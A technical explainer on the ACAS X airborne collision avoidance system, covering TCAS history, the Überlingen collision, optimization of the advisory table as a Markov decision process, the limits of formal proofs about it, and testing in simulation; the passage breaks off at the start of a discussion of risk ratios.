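# ACAS X: modeling and verifying an aircraft collision avoidance system, layer by layer

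## The collision avoidance problem and the parts of a safety argument

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that aircraft carry to avoid hitting one another. The equipment tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs the pilot or the autopilot how to maneuver. It is a last layer of protection, since airspace design and air traffic control should already keep aircraft well apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of ACAS X as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry worldwide. The main difference is that engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, while ACAS X looks up its decisions in a numeric table that a computer optimized against a probabilistic model of aircraft and pilots.

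Nobody can judge whether such a table is sensible by reading it line by line. This is one reason ACAS X became a popular subject of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. The value of such a proof depends on the definition of a collision and on assumptions about how the aircraft move and how pilots respond to an instruction to climb.

### Encounters, near misses and alerts

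An encounter involves two aircraft. The ownship carries the collision avoidance system, and the intruder is the other one, which may or may not carry a system of its own. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, who examined the build of the airliner version that its developers labeled run 13, define it as the two aircraft being within 500 ft of each other horizontally and within 100 ft vertically. With $r$ for the horizontal distance and $h$ for the difference in altitude, an NMAC happens if at any moment

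$$|r| \le 500 \text{ ft} \quad \text{and} \quad |h| \le 100 \text{ ft}.$$

An NMAC occurs only when both conditions hold at the same moment. Together they define a flat cylinder around the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall, which the intruder must not enter. Jeannin and colleagues call this cylinder a puck. Two aircraft can have an NMAC without touching, so the definition already contains some margin.

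Two jets that meet head-on at a combined 900 knots close about 1,520 ft every second, so the intruder crosses the width of the puck in roughly two thirds of a second. Forty seconds earlier, the aircraft were ten nautical miles apart. A collision avoidance system therefore has to act on a prediction, and most of its possible failures are errors in that prediction.

TCAS gives the crew two kinds of message. The milder one is a traffic alert, officially called a "traffic advisory". A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the display highlights the intruder, so that the pilots can look for it and get ready. The stronger one is a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", with the required vertical speed shown on an instrument. Only the resolution advisory tells the crew to act, and "advisory" on its own will mean this kind. FAA training slides state that crews shall not maneuver in response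 to a traffic alert, and give its time threshold as 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, compared with 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

Congress required TCAS after two collisions involving airliners, over San Diego in 1978 (144 deaths) and over Cerritos, California, in 1986 (82 deaths). Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tell this history from inside MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to build TCAS and then pioneered its replacement. They describe the logic as it stood in 2012, and its skeleton is short:

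1. Extend both flight paths as straight lines. Estimate the time until the aircraft are closest, and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, an advisory is necessary.
2. Simulate a standard climb and a standard descent. In both simulations the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Pick the direction that leaves more separation.
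3. Simulate several vertical speeds in that direction, and pick the gentlest one that still gives the required separation.

For a head-on encounter, the time in the first step is distance divided by closing speed. When one aircraft drifts slowly toward another, this time stays long even if the two are already close, so the thresholds also include distances. The FAA's slides give these as 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory.

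TCAS adds many hand-written rules to this basic logic. According to another part of the FAA slides, if climbing and descending would both give enough vertical separation, TCAS gives priority to the direction that does not take the aircraft through the intruder's altitude. Other rules compensate for noisy sensors, determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an existing advisory, or handle several intruders at once. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units also exchange messages so that they do not both advise a climb. If they select incompatible directions at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse.

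Each rule addresses a problem that somebody found. But steps 2 and 3 use a deterministic model. For each advisory, the model predicts only one future, in which the pilot waits 5 seconds, pulls at 0.25 g and holds the advised rate.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board were cruising on crossing courses at a nominal 36,000 ft over southern Germany. Both aircraft carried TCAS. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed what followed almost second by second in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

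| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154M |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins to instruct the crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Descend, descend" | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | Still descending |
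| 21:35:24 | Still descending | TCAS: "Increase climb"; descent continues at about 1,800 ft/min |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. So for 36 seconds both aircraft descended, although the TCAS instructions were for one to descend and the other to climb.

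Kochenderfer and colleagues, who were designing the successor to TCAS, judged in hindsight that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had recognized that one crew was not complying and reversed the other aircraft's advisory from a descent to a climb. The BFU identified causes outside the TCAS logic. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict late and that the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The underlying causes were that the rules on what crews should do with TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested.

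The Boeing also did not follow the single trajectory that the deterministic TCAS logic had computed, even though its crew complied promptly. According to the report, they switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advisory, but the aircraft did not reach a descent rate of 1,500 ft/min until about 14 seconds after the advisory. The standard maneuver in the TCAS logic, a 5-second wait followed by a 0.25 g acceleration, reaches that rate in about 8 seconds.

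Engineers repaired the specific weakness. According to a 2018 MIT Lincoln Laboratory project report, a change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004 in response to European observations of problems when one aircraft does not follow its advisory. The FAA booklet on TCAS II version 7.1 lists better reversals in "vertical chase" situations, in which one aircraft follows the other up or down.

### Why the FAA started over

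Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that continuing to add a rule for each accident would not make the logic robust in general, since the next departure from the assumed behavior would need its own fix. They also give reasons unrelated to disobedient pilots.

The most pressing problem with TCAS was that it issued many advisories in safe situations. In more than four years of US monitoring data, 51% of resolution advisories came from encounters in which the aircraft were flying by sight with an intended 500 ft of vertical separation, and another 12% came from approaches to parallel runways. The FAA planned to use satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would have made these alerts too frequent to be useful. TCAS also depended on one kind of radio surveillance and required climb rates and electrical power that small aircraft, and especially drones, often lack. Fixing these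 problems would have meant rewriting most of the TCAS rules.

ACAS X puts the complexity in the table, so that engineers can change the system's behavior by computing a new table and loading it, with no change to the code. The same approach can serve quite different aircraft, and hence the family:

| Variant | Intended for |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways |
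| ACAS Xu | Large unmanned aircraft |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other rotorcraft, including urban air taxis |

*ACAS X*, a project page from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC, gives these roles for every variant except Xo. Xa gives only vertical advisories, as TCAS does, while Xu can also advise turns, so a proof about climbing and descending does not carry over to all of Xu's advisories. A result about "ACAS X" always concerns one variant, and usually one numbered build of it.

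### Model, specification, verifier

Checking a claim that such a system is safe requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A *specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that either proves the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows or bounds the probability that it fails to.

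This wording of the division comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. They don't claim that the three parts are new, and they trace the idea back to a problem-solving program from 1961. They write about AI in general, and ACAS X is not among their eight worked examples. The teams that verified ACAS X did their first work years earlier, without these terms, but the terms fit what they did.

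In the 2015 proof by Jeannin and colleagues, for example, the model has the intruder flying in a straight line at constant speed. The ownship also flies straight as seen from above, but it may change its vertical speed. After an ordinary advisory, the pilot responds within 5 seconds and with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of g. Sensors are perfect. The specification is that no NMAC ever occurs. The verifier is a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a logic.

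That model uses the same 5 seconds and quarter of g as TCAS, but treats them as bounds. TCAS assumes one pilot who takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, while the proof covers every pilot who takes *at most* 5 seconds and accelerates *at least* that hard. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model permits a set of behaviors without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the technique for human behavior, which is hard to predict but often possible to bound. The optimization behind the ACAS X table uses a third kind of model, which does assign probabilities to behaviors. A proof about ACAS X and its optimized table can therefore rest on different assumptions.

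Some checks don't need a world model. One can prove that a system never gives a certain output for certain inputs, for example that it never advises a left turn when the intruder is close on the left. But determining whether the aircraft will then miss each other requires a model of how they move.

### What a guarantee relative to a model promises

The theorem of Jeannin and colleagues has the form

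$$p \rightarrow [\alpha]\, q,$$

which reads: if condition $p$ holds at the start, then after every possible run of the process $\alpha$, condition $q$ holds. Here $p$ describes the starting positions and speeds, $\alpha$ is the model of advisories and motion, and $q$ is the absence of an NMAC. The arrow and the brackets are where the promise stops. If the encounter starts outside $p$, or the aircraft do something that $\alpha$ does not contain, the theorem is still true and has no bearing on what happens next.

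The 2015 model does not cover the Überlingen collision. If the Tupolev is treated as the ownship, its pilot did not follow the advisory, and if the Boeing is, the intruder changed its vertical speed during the encounter. Jeannin and colleagues state that the model also does not handle turns, or an intruder with its own collision avoidance system. They argue that most planes fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. This seems right as a minimum, but it leaves out of the proof the accident that best explains the need for a new system.

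Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much errors in a model can weaken a proof. If a system provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the specification holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one step per second, a 40-second encounter and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 96%, which is rather weak assurance given how accurate the model seems. The bound is pessimistic, since many departures from a model do no harm. But $\epsilon$ has to come from data about real pilots and real sensors, because a theorem prover can't derive it.

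Andrew Dickson, a critic of the guaranteed-safety program, notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that today's drones come with no proof that they cannot crash. He argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, examples would come to mind at once. The airliner proof is not an example either if a proof must be unconditional to count, because it holds only under certain conditions. Its value depends on how often those conditions are met.

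One condition no improvement of the model can remove. As Jeannin and colleagues note, if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and too close to maneuver, no flyable advisory prevents an NMAC. The standard pilot response shows roughly where "too close" begins. Let both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, and let the ownship receive an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft per second. The pilot waits 5 seconds. At a quarter of g (about 8 ft/s²) the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the advised rate, and gains 39 ft on the way. The remaining 61 ft take another 2.4 seconds:

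$$5 + 3.1 + 2.4 \approx 10.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

At a closing speed of 900 knots, the aircraft cover more than two and a half nautical miles in that time. For this pilot and this climb, an advisory issued with less time remaining fails, however good the logic behind it. A faster pilot or a steeper climb reduces the time needed, but even with an instant reaction the same climb takes about 5.5 seconds.

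No collision avoidance system can therefore guarantee that an NMAC will never occur. A proof has to address the narrower question of which positions and speeds allow a given advisory to keep the aircraft apart. Measuring how the system performs over all encounters, including those in which no advisory could prevent an NMAC, requires counting NMACs in simulations with and without the system.

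## 2009 to 2012: Optimizing the advisory table with a Markov decision process

The first optimized tables were research prototypes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) computed a table for a system that had only two advisories, climb and descend, and could not change an advisory after issuing it. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) let the system change its advisories and added turning aircraft, unpredictable pilots and noisy sensors to the model. Both prototypes advised only on vertical speed.

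The Lincoln Laboratory team weighted each possible future by its probability and looked for the advisory with the best average result. TCAS, by contrast, predicts a single future. Another alternative is to search through every maneuver the aircraft could make and alert whenever one of them leads to an NMAC. That system would miss few threats, but it would alert so often that pilots would comply less, and its needless maneuvers could send an aircraft toward a third one.

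### States, actions and random motion

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequence of decisions. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a cost $C(s,a)$. Its defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters must be part of the state.

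In the 2011 prototype, a state has five variables:

| Variable | Values on the grid |
|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach, seen from above | 0 to 40 s, every second |
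| Advisory in force, and seconds until the pilot responds | 23 values |

That makes 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 combinations, or about 8.7 million cut-points.

Using time instead of distance lets one table cover every closing speed. The last variable records the relevant history. Right after a first advisory to descend, its value is "descend, 4 seconds to go", and it counts down each second until the pilot reacts. Without this variable, an aircraft about to descend could have the same state as one that will continue level, and the Markov assumption would fail.

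Once per second, the system picks one of seven actions. One is to give no advisory, which is the output "clear of conflict" (COC). Two issue a first advisory, either to climb or to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The modeled pilot responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of g, as TCAS assumes. The other four actions strengthen an existing advisory to 2,500 ft/min, weaken it again or reverse its direction, and the modeled pilot responds to these after 3 seconds with a third of g.

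The model gives the ownship a random vertical acceleration each second whenever its pilot is not carrying out an advisory. The acceleration is drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². The intruder always moves this way because the model assumes it has no collision avoidance system. The model therefore treats an intruder that descends against its own advisory, as the Tupolev did over Überlingen, like any other intruder.

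The computation replaces the bell curves with five weighted cases to keep the sums short. In one case, with weight 1/3, neither aircraft accelerates. In the other four, with weight 1/6 each, exactly one aircraft accelerates, either up or down.

### The costs are the specification

The designers never tell the system when to alert. They set prices, and the behavior follows from them:

| Event | Cost |
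|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

Here an NMAC means less than 100 ft of vertical separation when the time to closest approach reaches zero. The negative cost is a small reward that favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

Only the ratios between the costs matter. One NMAC is as bad as a hundred alerts, so an alert is worthwhile, roughly, if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and for other experiments in the same report they set the cost of an alert to 0.001 or 0.1.

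The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues suggests first deciding how safe the system has to be and then looking for the alert cost that produces that level of safety, because people find it difficult to think in relative costs. The ACAS X program did something similar. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, a team of experts supplied target rates or general recommendations, such as fewer reversals, and the engineers adjusted the logic and simulated it again, over six rounds.

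This is a reasonable way to set the penalties, but the values were chosen because they produced behavior the experts found acceptable in simulation, not because they measure the harm done by a collision or an alert. A proof that a table is optimal for its penalties doesn't show that the penalties are right.

### Solving backward in time

Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost that any strategy can achieve from state $s$ with $k$ seconds left. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, computes it from the costs one second later:

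$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the score of action $a$, written $J_k(s,a)$. It is the immediate cost plus the average future cost if every later decision is optimal. The logic table consists of these scores, with lower scores being better.

At closest approach there is nothing left to decide, so $J_0$ is 1 in an NMAC and 0 everywhere else. The computer uses $J_0$ to calculate the scores for one second earlier, then uses those to calculate the scores for two seconds earlier, and so on, a method called dynamic programming. Kochenderfer and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the collision avoidance model has more possible trajectories than the universe has particles. The computer never has to list them, because it needs only the results for one second to calculate those for the second before.

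In a toy example, the ownship's altitude relative to the intruder is measured in steps. A difference of 0 at closest approach is an NMAC and carries a penalty of 1. Each second with an advisory adds a penalty of 0.01. Without an advisory, the difference stays the same with probability 0.6 and moves one step up or one step down with probability 0.2 each. "Climb" moves it one step up with probability 0.8 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.2. "Descend" has the same probabilities but moves it down.

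Suppose the ownship is at step 0 with one second left. Waiting leads to an NMAC with probability 0.6, so its expected cost is 0.60. Climbing has an expected cost of 0.21, which is 0.01 for the advisory plus 0.2 for the remaining risk. At step 1, the expected cost is 0.20 for waiting and only 0.01 for climbing, because a climb cannot take the aircraft back down to step 0.

With two seconds left at step 0, the calculation uses these results:

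$$\text{climb: } 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.21 = 0.06$$

$$\text{wait: } 0.6 \times 0.21 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.13$$

The last term for waiting is the drift down to step −1, where the best action is to descend.

| Step | 1 s left: wait | 1 s left: climb | 2 s left: wait | 2 s left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **0.21** | 0.13 | **0.06** |
| 1 | 0.20 | **0.01** | 0.048 | **0.012** |
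| 2 | **0** | 0.01 | **0.002** | 0.01 |

At step 2, waiting is best. An NMAC is impossible with one second left. It is possible with two seconds left, but there will still be time to climb if the aircraft drift toward each other.

The score of 0.13 for waiting at step 0 is low for the same reason. If nobody ever acted, the probability of an NMAC from there would be 0.44. Many earlier designs computed a probability of this kind and alerted when it crossed a threshold. A rule based on the 0.44 alone leaves out the option of alerting a second later, which the Bellman equation includes.

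If the cost of an advisory rises from 0.01 to 0.25 per second, the optimal policy at step 1, with one second left, is to wait. Climbing still avoids the NMAC with certainty, but it costs 0.25, while waiting costs 0.20. The policy therefore accepts a 20% risk of an NMAC although a safe maneuver is available. This is the correct solution for these costs, since 0.25 per second makes four seconds of alerting as bad as an NMAC. Any advisory cost above 0.20 per second would give the same policy at this step.

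### Between the cut-points

Aircraft are rarely exactly at a cut-point. If the intruder is 230 ft above, the system adds 70% of the score at 200 ft to 30% of the score at 300 ft. With four continuous variables, it takes a weighted average over the 16 corners of the surrounding cell. The table stores a score for every available advisory, not just the best advisory, because the system could not sensibly average "climb" with "descend".

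The computer uses the same weights to build the transition probabilities, which distorts the modeled motion. If an ownship climbs at a steady 1,500 ft/min toward a level intruder 200 ft above it, the gap after one second is 175 ft, which is not on the grid. The model therefore leaves the gap at 200 ft with probability 0.75 and shrinks it to 100 ft with probability 0.25. The average is still 175 ft, but a 25 ft change that should be certain is now random. Over 20 seconds of the same climb, this randomness produces a standard deviation of about 190 ft, nearly twice the vertical limit of an NMAC.

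A finer grid would reduce the effect, but halving the spacing of all four continuous variables makes the table about 16 times as large, and each added variable multiplies its size again. The number of variables was the main constraint on the approach.

Within that constraint, the computations were small. The 2010 prototype had 2.14 million states, and a desktop computer solved it within seconds. The 2011 prototype's table took less than a minute to compute on one processor core and filled 263 megabytes. For ACAS X, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that the table had up to 10 million states, took about 10 minutes to compute and filled about 300 megabytes. They added that this computation would have been impossible when TCAS was first developed.

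### The notch

Engineers inspect such a table by plotting it. They fix the vertical rates and the current advisory, put time on one axis and relative altitude on the other, and color each point by the best action. For two aircraft in level flight, most of the plot is as expected, with "descend" where the intruder is slightly above and "climb" where it is slightly below.

The table gives no advisory in the last five seconds before closest approach, even on a collision course, because the modeled pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. An advisory this late would change nothing and still incur a penalty of 0.01.

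The other feature, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, is a notch in the alerting region where the intruder is at almost the same altitude and some time remains. The system does not alert there, though it would if the intruder were somewhat higher or lower. The team's explanation is that random motion will soon put one aircraft above the other, and an advisory issued before then may be unnecessary or have to be reversed. TCAS has no such delay. The 2012 plots come from a highly simplified model and do not show the actual behavior of ACAS X, but the 2011 prototype has the notch too.

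The toy case also produces a notch, if an advisory costs 0.09 per second. With two seconds left, the scores are:

| Step | Wait | Climb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.210** | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.112 | **0.108** |
| 2 | **0.018** | 0.090 |

The policy alerts at step 1 but waits at step 0, where the danger is greater. At step 0, climbing at once lowers the probability of an NMAC from 12% to 4%, but adds a full second of alerting, because the aircraft will need an advisory in the last second either way. The gain is 0.08 and the alerting penalty is 0.09. At step 1, climbing at once lowers the probability from 4% to zero and adds only 0.4 seconds of alerting on average, for a gain of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.036. The notch is correct for the problem the designers posed, but it depends on the penalties they set, and it disappears if the alerting penalty is below 0.08 or above 0.10 per second.

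### Pilots who respond late, or not at all

The table issues no advisories in the last five seconds solely because of the pilot model, and real pilots do not fit that model. The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues cites monitoring data from the Boston area for 2005 and 2006. Only 13% of pilot responses met the TCAS assumption of a reaction within 5 seconds and a vertical rate of 1,500 ft/min. In another 63% of cases, pilots maneuvered in the right direction but more slowly or more gently than assumed. In the remaining 24%, they maneuvered in the opposite direction, in some cases probably because they had seen the other aircraft and decided that the advisory was unnecessary.

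For the 2011 prototype, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried modeling pilots with a random response delay. In each second after a first advisory, the pilot begins to respond with probability 1/6. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but a third of them take longer than that, and 13% take longer than 10 seconds. After a change of advisory, the probability is 1/4 per second and the average delay is 3 seconds.

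This leaves open what a pilot does in the few seconds between hearing a reversal and acting on it. The report compares a simpler model, in which a pilot who does not respond at once drops the old advisory and flies on at random, with a more detailed one, in which this pilot keeps following the old advisory. With the same penalties and the same aircraft, the two models produce visibly different tables. Suppose the ownship is descending toward an intruder below it. In the simpler model, announcing a reversal stops the descent immediately, even if the pilot has not begun to climb, which makes reversals look safer than they are. With the more detailed model, the table calls for a reversal in a larger region, so that the pilot has time to react, and it strengthens the descent in some places where the other table never does.

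Neither model includes a pilot who maneuvers against a first advisory, although pilots did this in a quarter of the Boston cases and in the Tupolev. Both also leave out variation in how hard pilots pull. The report proposes fitting a better model to radar recordings. By 2012, the ACAS X model gave some probability to a wide range of response delays.

### Splitting off the horizontal motion

So far the time to closest approach has been a known number that falls by one each second, which is true only if the aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed. If they can turn, the time is uncertain, and the state must also include their horizontal positions and speeds. A full description takes 11 variables, according to the 2010 report. With 21 values each, they would give $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ states.

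Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid this by splitting the problem into vertical and horizontal motion. Advisories change only the vertical motion, so only that part involves decisions, and the horizontal part just needs a forecast.

For the vertical part, the computer assumes that the intruder will come within 500 ft horizontally in exactly $k$ seconds, and computes the scores $J_k(s_c,a)$ for every $k$ up to 39. The state $s_c$ contains the relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the advisory state. The horizontal part needs only three variables: the distance, the relative speed, and the angle between the direction of relative motion and the direction to the intruder. The model assumes that both aircraft accelerate at random. For each of about 730,000 horizontal states $s_u$, another backward computation gives the probability $D_k(s_u)$ that the intruder first comes within 500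 ft after $k$ seconds.

In flight, the system combines the two tables:

$$J(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{39} D_k(s_u)\, J_k(s_c,a) + D_{\text{later}}(s_u)\, J_{\text{later}}(s_c,a).$$

The last term covers cases where the intruder does not come that close within the 39 seconds. Together the tables fill about 500 megabytes, whereas a single table over all the variables would need more than a terabyte.

In one encounter from the report, a simple calculation from distance and closing speed put the intruder about 22 seconds away when the system first alerted. The forecast gave a 40% probability that the intruder would stay outside 500 ft for at least 40 seconds, and an average of 12 seconds until it came within that distance if it did not. With these weights, the formula gave scores of 0.0093 for descending, 0.0097 for no advisory and 0.0113 for climbing. The system chose the advisory to descend because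 it had the lowest score, though by less than 5%.

The split assumes that climbing and descending don't affect horizontal motion, which is plausible for an airliner but rules out the same split for a system that also advises turns. The vertical calculation also ends as soon as the intruder comes within 500 ft, on the assumption that the aircraft have by then either had an NMAC or missed each other. But two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for many seconds, so the designers added five extra rounds of computation at time zero to let the system alert in such cases.

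There is also a subtler loss, because each $J_k$ is computed as if the time remaining were known to be exactly $k$ seconds. Averaging these scores over $k$ afterward is not the same as finding the best decision when the time is uncertain, so the report calls the combined result approximately optimal.

### Sensor noise enters only in flight

The table contains scores for exact states, but sensors measure states with some error. The 2011 simulations modeled the TCAS surveillance unit with error standard deviations of 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and with altitudes rounded to 25 ft. At five nautical miles, a 10-degree bearing error shifts the estimated position sideways by nearly one nautical mile.

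The system therefore maintains a belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each possible state and which every new measurement updates. It then picks the advisory with the best average score:

$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a).$$

In the toy case with the original penalties, suppose one second is left and the ownship is at step 2 with probability 0.6 and at step 0 with probability 0.4. A system that used only the most likely state would wait. A system that weights the scores by these probabilities climbs, because the average score is lower for climbing (0.09) than for waiting (0.24).

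The belief also covers whether the crew is following the advisory. The system cannot observe this directly, so it infers it from the vertical rate. According to the report, the inference may become unstable if the crew behaves in a way that the pilot model does not account for.

An advantage of this arrangement is that the table does not depend on the sensor. To install a better sensor, engineers replace the software that computes the belief and keep the same scores. The disadvantage is that $J(s,a)$ assumes perfect knowledge of the state from the next second on, so the average accounts for current uncertainty about the state but ignores any future uncertainty about it.

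In the toy case, suppose two seconds are left and the ownship is equally likely to be at step 1 or step −1. The average cost is 0.048 for waiting and 0.096 for climbing, so the system waits. But the 0.048 is correct only if the system learns a second later which aircraft is higher. If the sensor provides no new information, the expected cost is 0.24 for waiting and 0.18 for climbing at once, so the system should have climbed.

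Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect the approximation to work well in practice because it tends to fail when some actions would greatly reduce the uncertainty, and an advisory to climb or descend hardly affects how well the sensors track the intruder. This reasoning is sound for that type of failure, but it does not cover the toy case, where the approximation fails even though no action provides any information. How often this matters depends on how quickly uncertainty about the intruder's state shrinks in the real system. Altitude reports are fairly accurate, but bearing is much less certain. The prototype used single best estimates for the intruder's altitude and vertical rate to save computing time.

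If both aircraft carry the system, each system has its own belief about the state of the encounter, and the two beliefs can differ. The report tests a scheme in which each aircraft computes the best pair of advisories and follows its own advisory from that pair. In one simulated encounter, each system estimated that its own aircraft was the higher one, and both advised a descent. The aircraft passed within 15 ft vertically and 356 ft horizontally. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos favored most a scheme that relies on the messages TCAS units already exchange.

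### What the optimum guarantees

For the simple costs of the 2010 prototype, optimality has a precise meaning. An NMAC costs 1 and the first alert in an encounter costs $\lambda$, so the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = P_\pi(\text{NMAC}) + \lambda\, P_\pi(\text{alert}).$$

A policy with the same alert rate as the optimal one but fewer NMACs would have an expected cost below the minimum, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a policy with the same NMAC rate and fewer alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues proved this in 2010 for any list of such events. The result is strong because it covers every possible set of hand-written rules.

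But the proof compares policies only inside the model, where the state is known and aircraft move according to the grid's transition probabilities. It also concerns averages. Even in the toy case, the optimal policy has an NMAC in 4% of encounters that start at step 0 with two seconds left, and a higher penalty for alerts raises that rate.

One can partly guard against a wrong model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos try a variant called robust dynamic programming, which uses several transition models $T_1, \ldots, T_N$ and assumes the worst of them at every step:

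$$J_k(s) = \min_a \max_i \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T_i(s,a,s')\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

They used three models, with random accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 ft/s². The resulting table was less sensitive to the true size of the accelerations, but it alerted more often when the penalties were left unchanged. It is robust to those three models, and to others only as far as they resemble them.

In the toy case, at step 2 with one second left, the table gives waiting a cost of zero because no transition in the model covers two steps in one second. If a real intruder covers two steps in that second, it causes an NMAC from a state that the table rates as perfectly safe. The table would still be optimal, in the sense that it has the lowest expected cost in the gridded model for the chosen cost values, but this guarantee does not limit the number of collisions among aircraft that move in ways the model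 does not include.

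## 2010 to 2016: Measuring the table in simulation and searching for its failures

The logic table is optimal only for the model that produced it. To learn how it performs outside that model, its developers ran it in simulations built from other models and from recordings of real flights. Later researchers searched for encounters in which it fails. These studies tested different versions of the logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured builds of the airliner logic in 2012 and 2013. Two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center rebuilt the 2011 prototype from its published description, and in 2015 another team tested a compiled prototype, version 0.8.5, obtained from the FAA.

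A simulation does not have the size limit that kept the optimization model small, so it can track horizontal positions, let the aircraft turn, add sensor errors, and draw the pilots' maneuvers from radar statistics instead of a bell curve. Using a separate model also makes the test more informative, because testing in the optimization model cannot show how much its omissions hurt performance.

### Where the test encounters come from

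Kochenderfer and colleagues used four sources in 2012:

| Source | Content | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed radar tracks | Over 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS issued an alert | Counting alerts in everyday traffic |
| Encounter models | Artificial encounters with the statistics of real airspace | Estimating the risk of an NMAC |
| Procedure-specific models | Routine operations such as approaches to parallel runways, with or without a blunder by a pilot or controller | Mistakes too rare to appear often in recordings |
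| Stress tests | Pairs of flight paths recorded before TCAS existed, altered to go beyond the recorded range | Unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve |

The replayed tracks come only from encounters in which TCAS alerted, so they reveal little about situations in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. Alert counts on these tracks therefore tend to favor ACAS X.

NMACs are so rare that even this many recordings give a poor estimate of their frequency, which is why the team needed an encounter model. The US model rests on nine months of national radar data, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, who drew millions of encounters from it. As Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), it consists of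 two Bayesian networks, which are sets of linked probability tables. One network describes the geometry of the two aircraft at their closest point. The other describes how the pilots' commands change over time. In outline, a test then runs as follows:

1. Draw a geometry from the first network and a sequence of pilot commands from the second.
2. Simulate the commands, and shift the two paths so that the aircraft meet in the chosen geometry. This determines where they start.
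3. Run the encounter without a collision avoidance system and record whether an NMAC occurs.
4. Run it again with the system, adding sensor noise and a simulated pilot who responds to the advisories.

The main result is the risk ratio:

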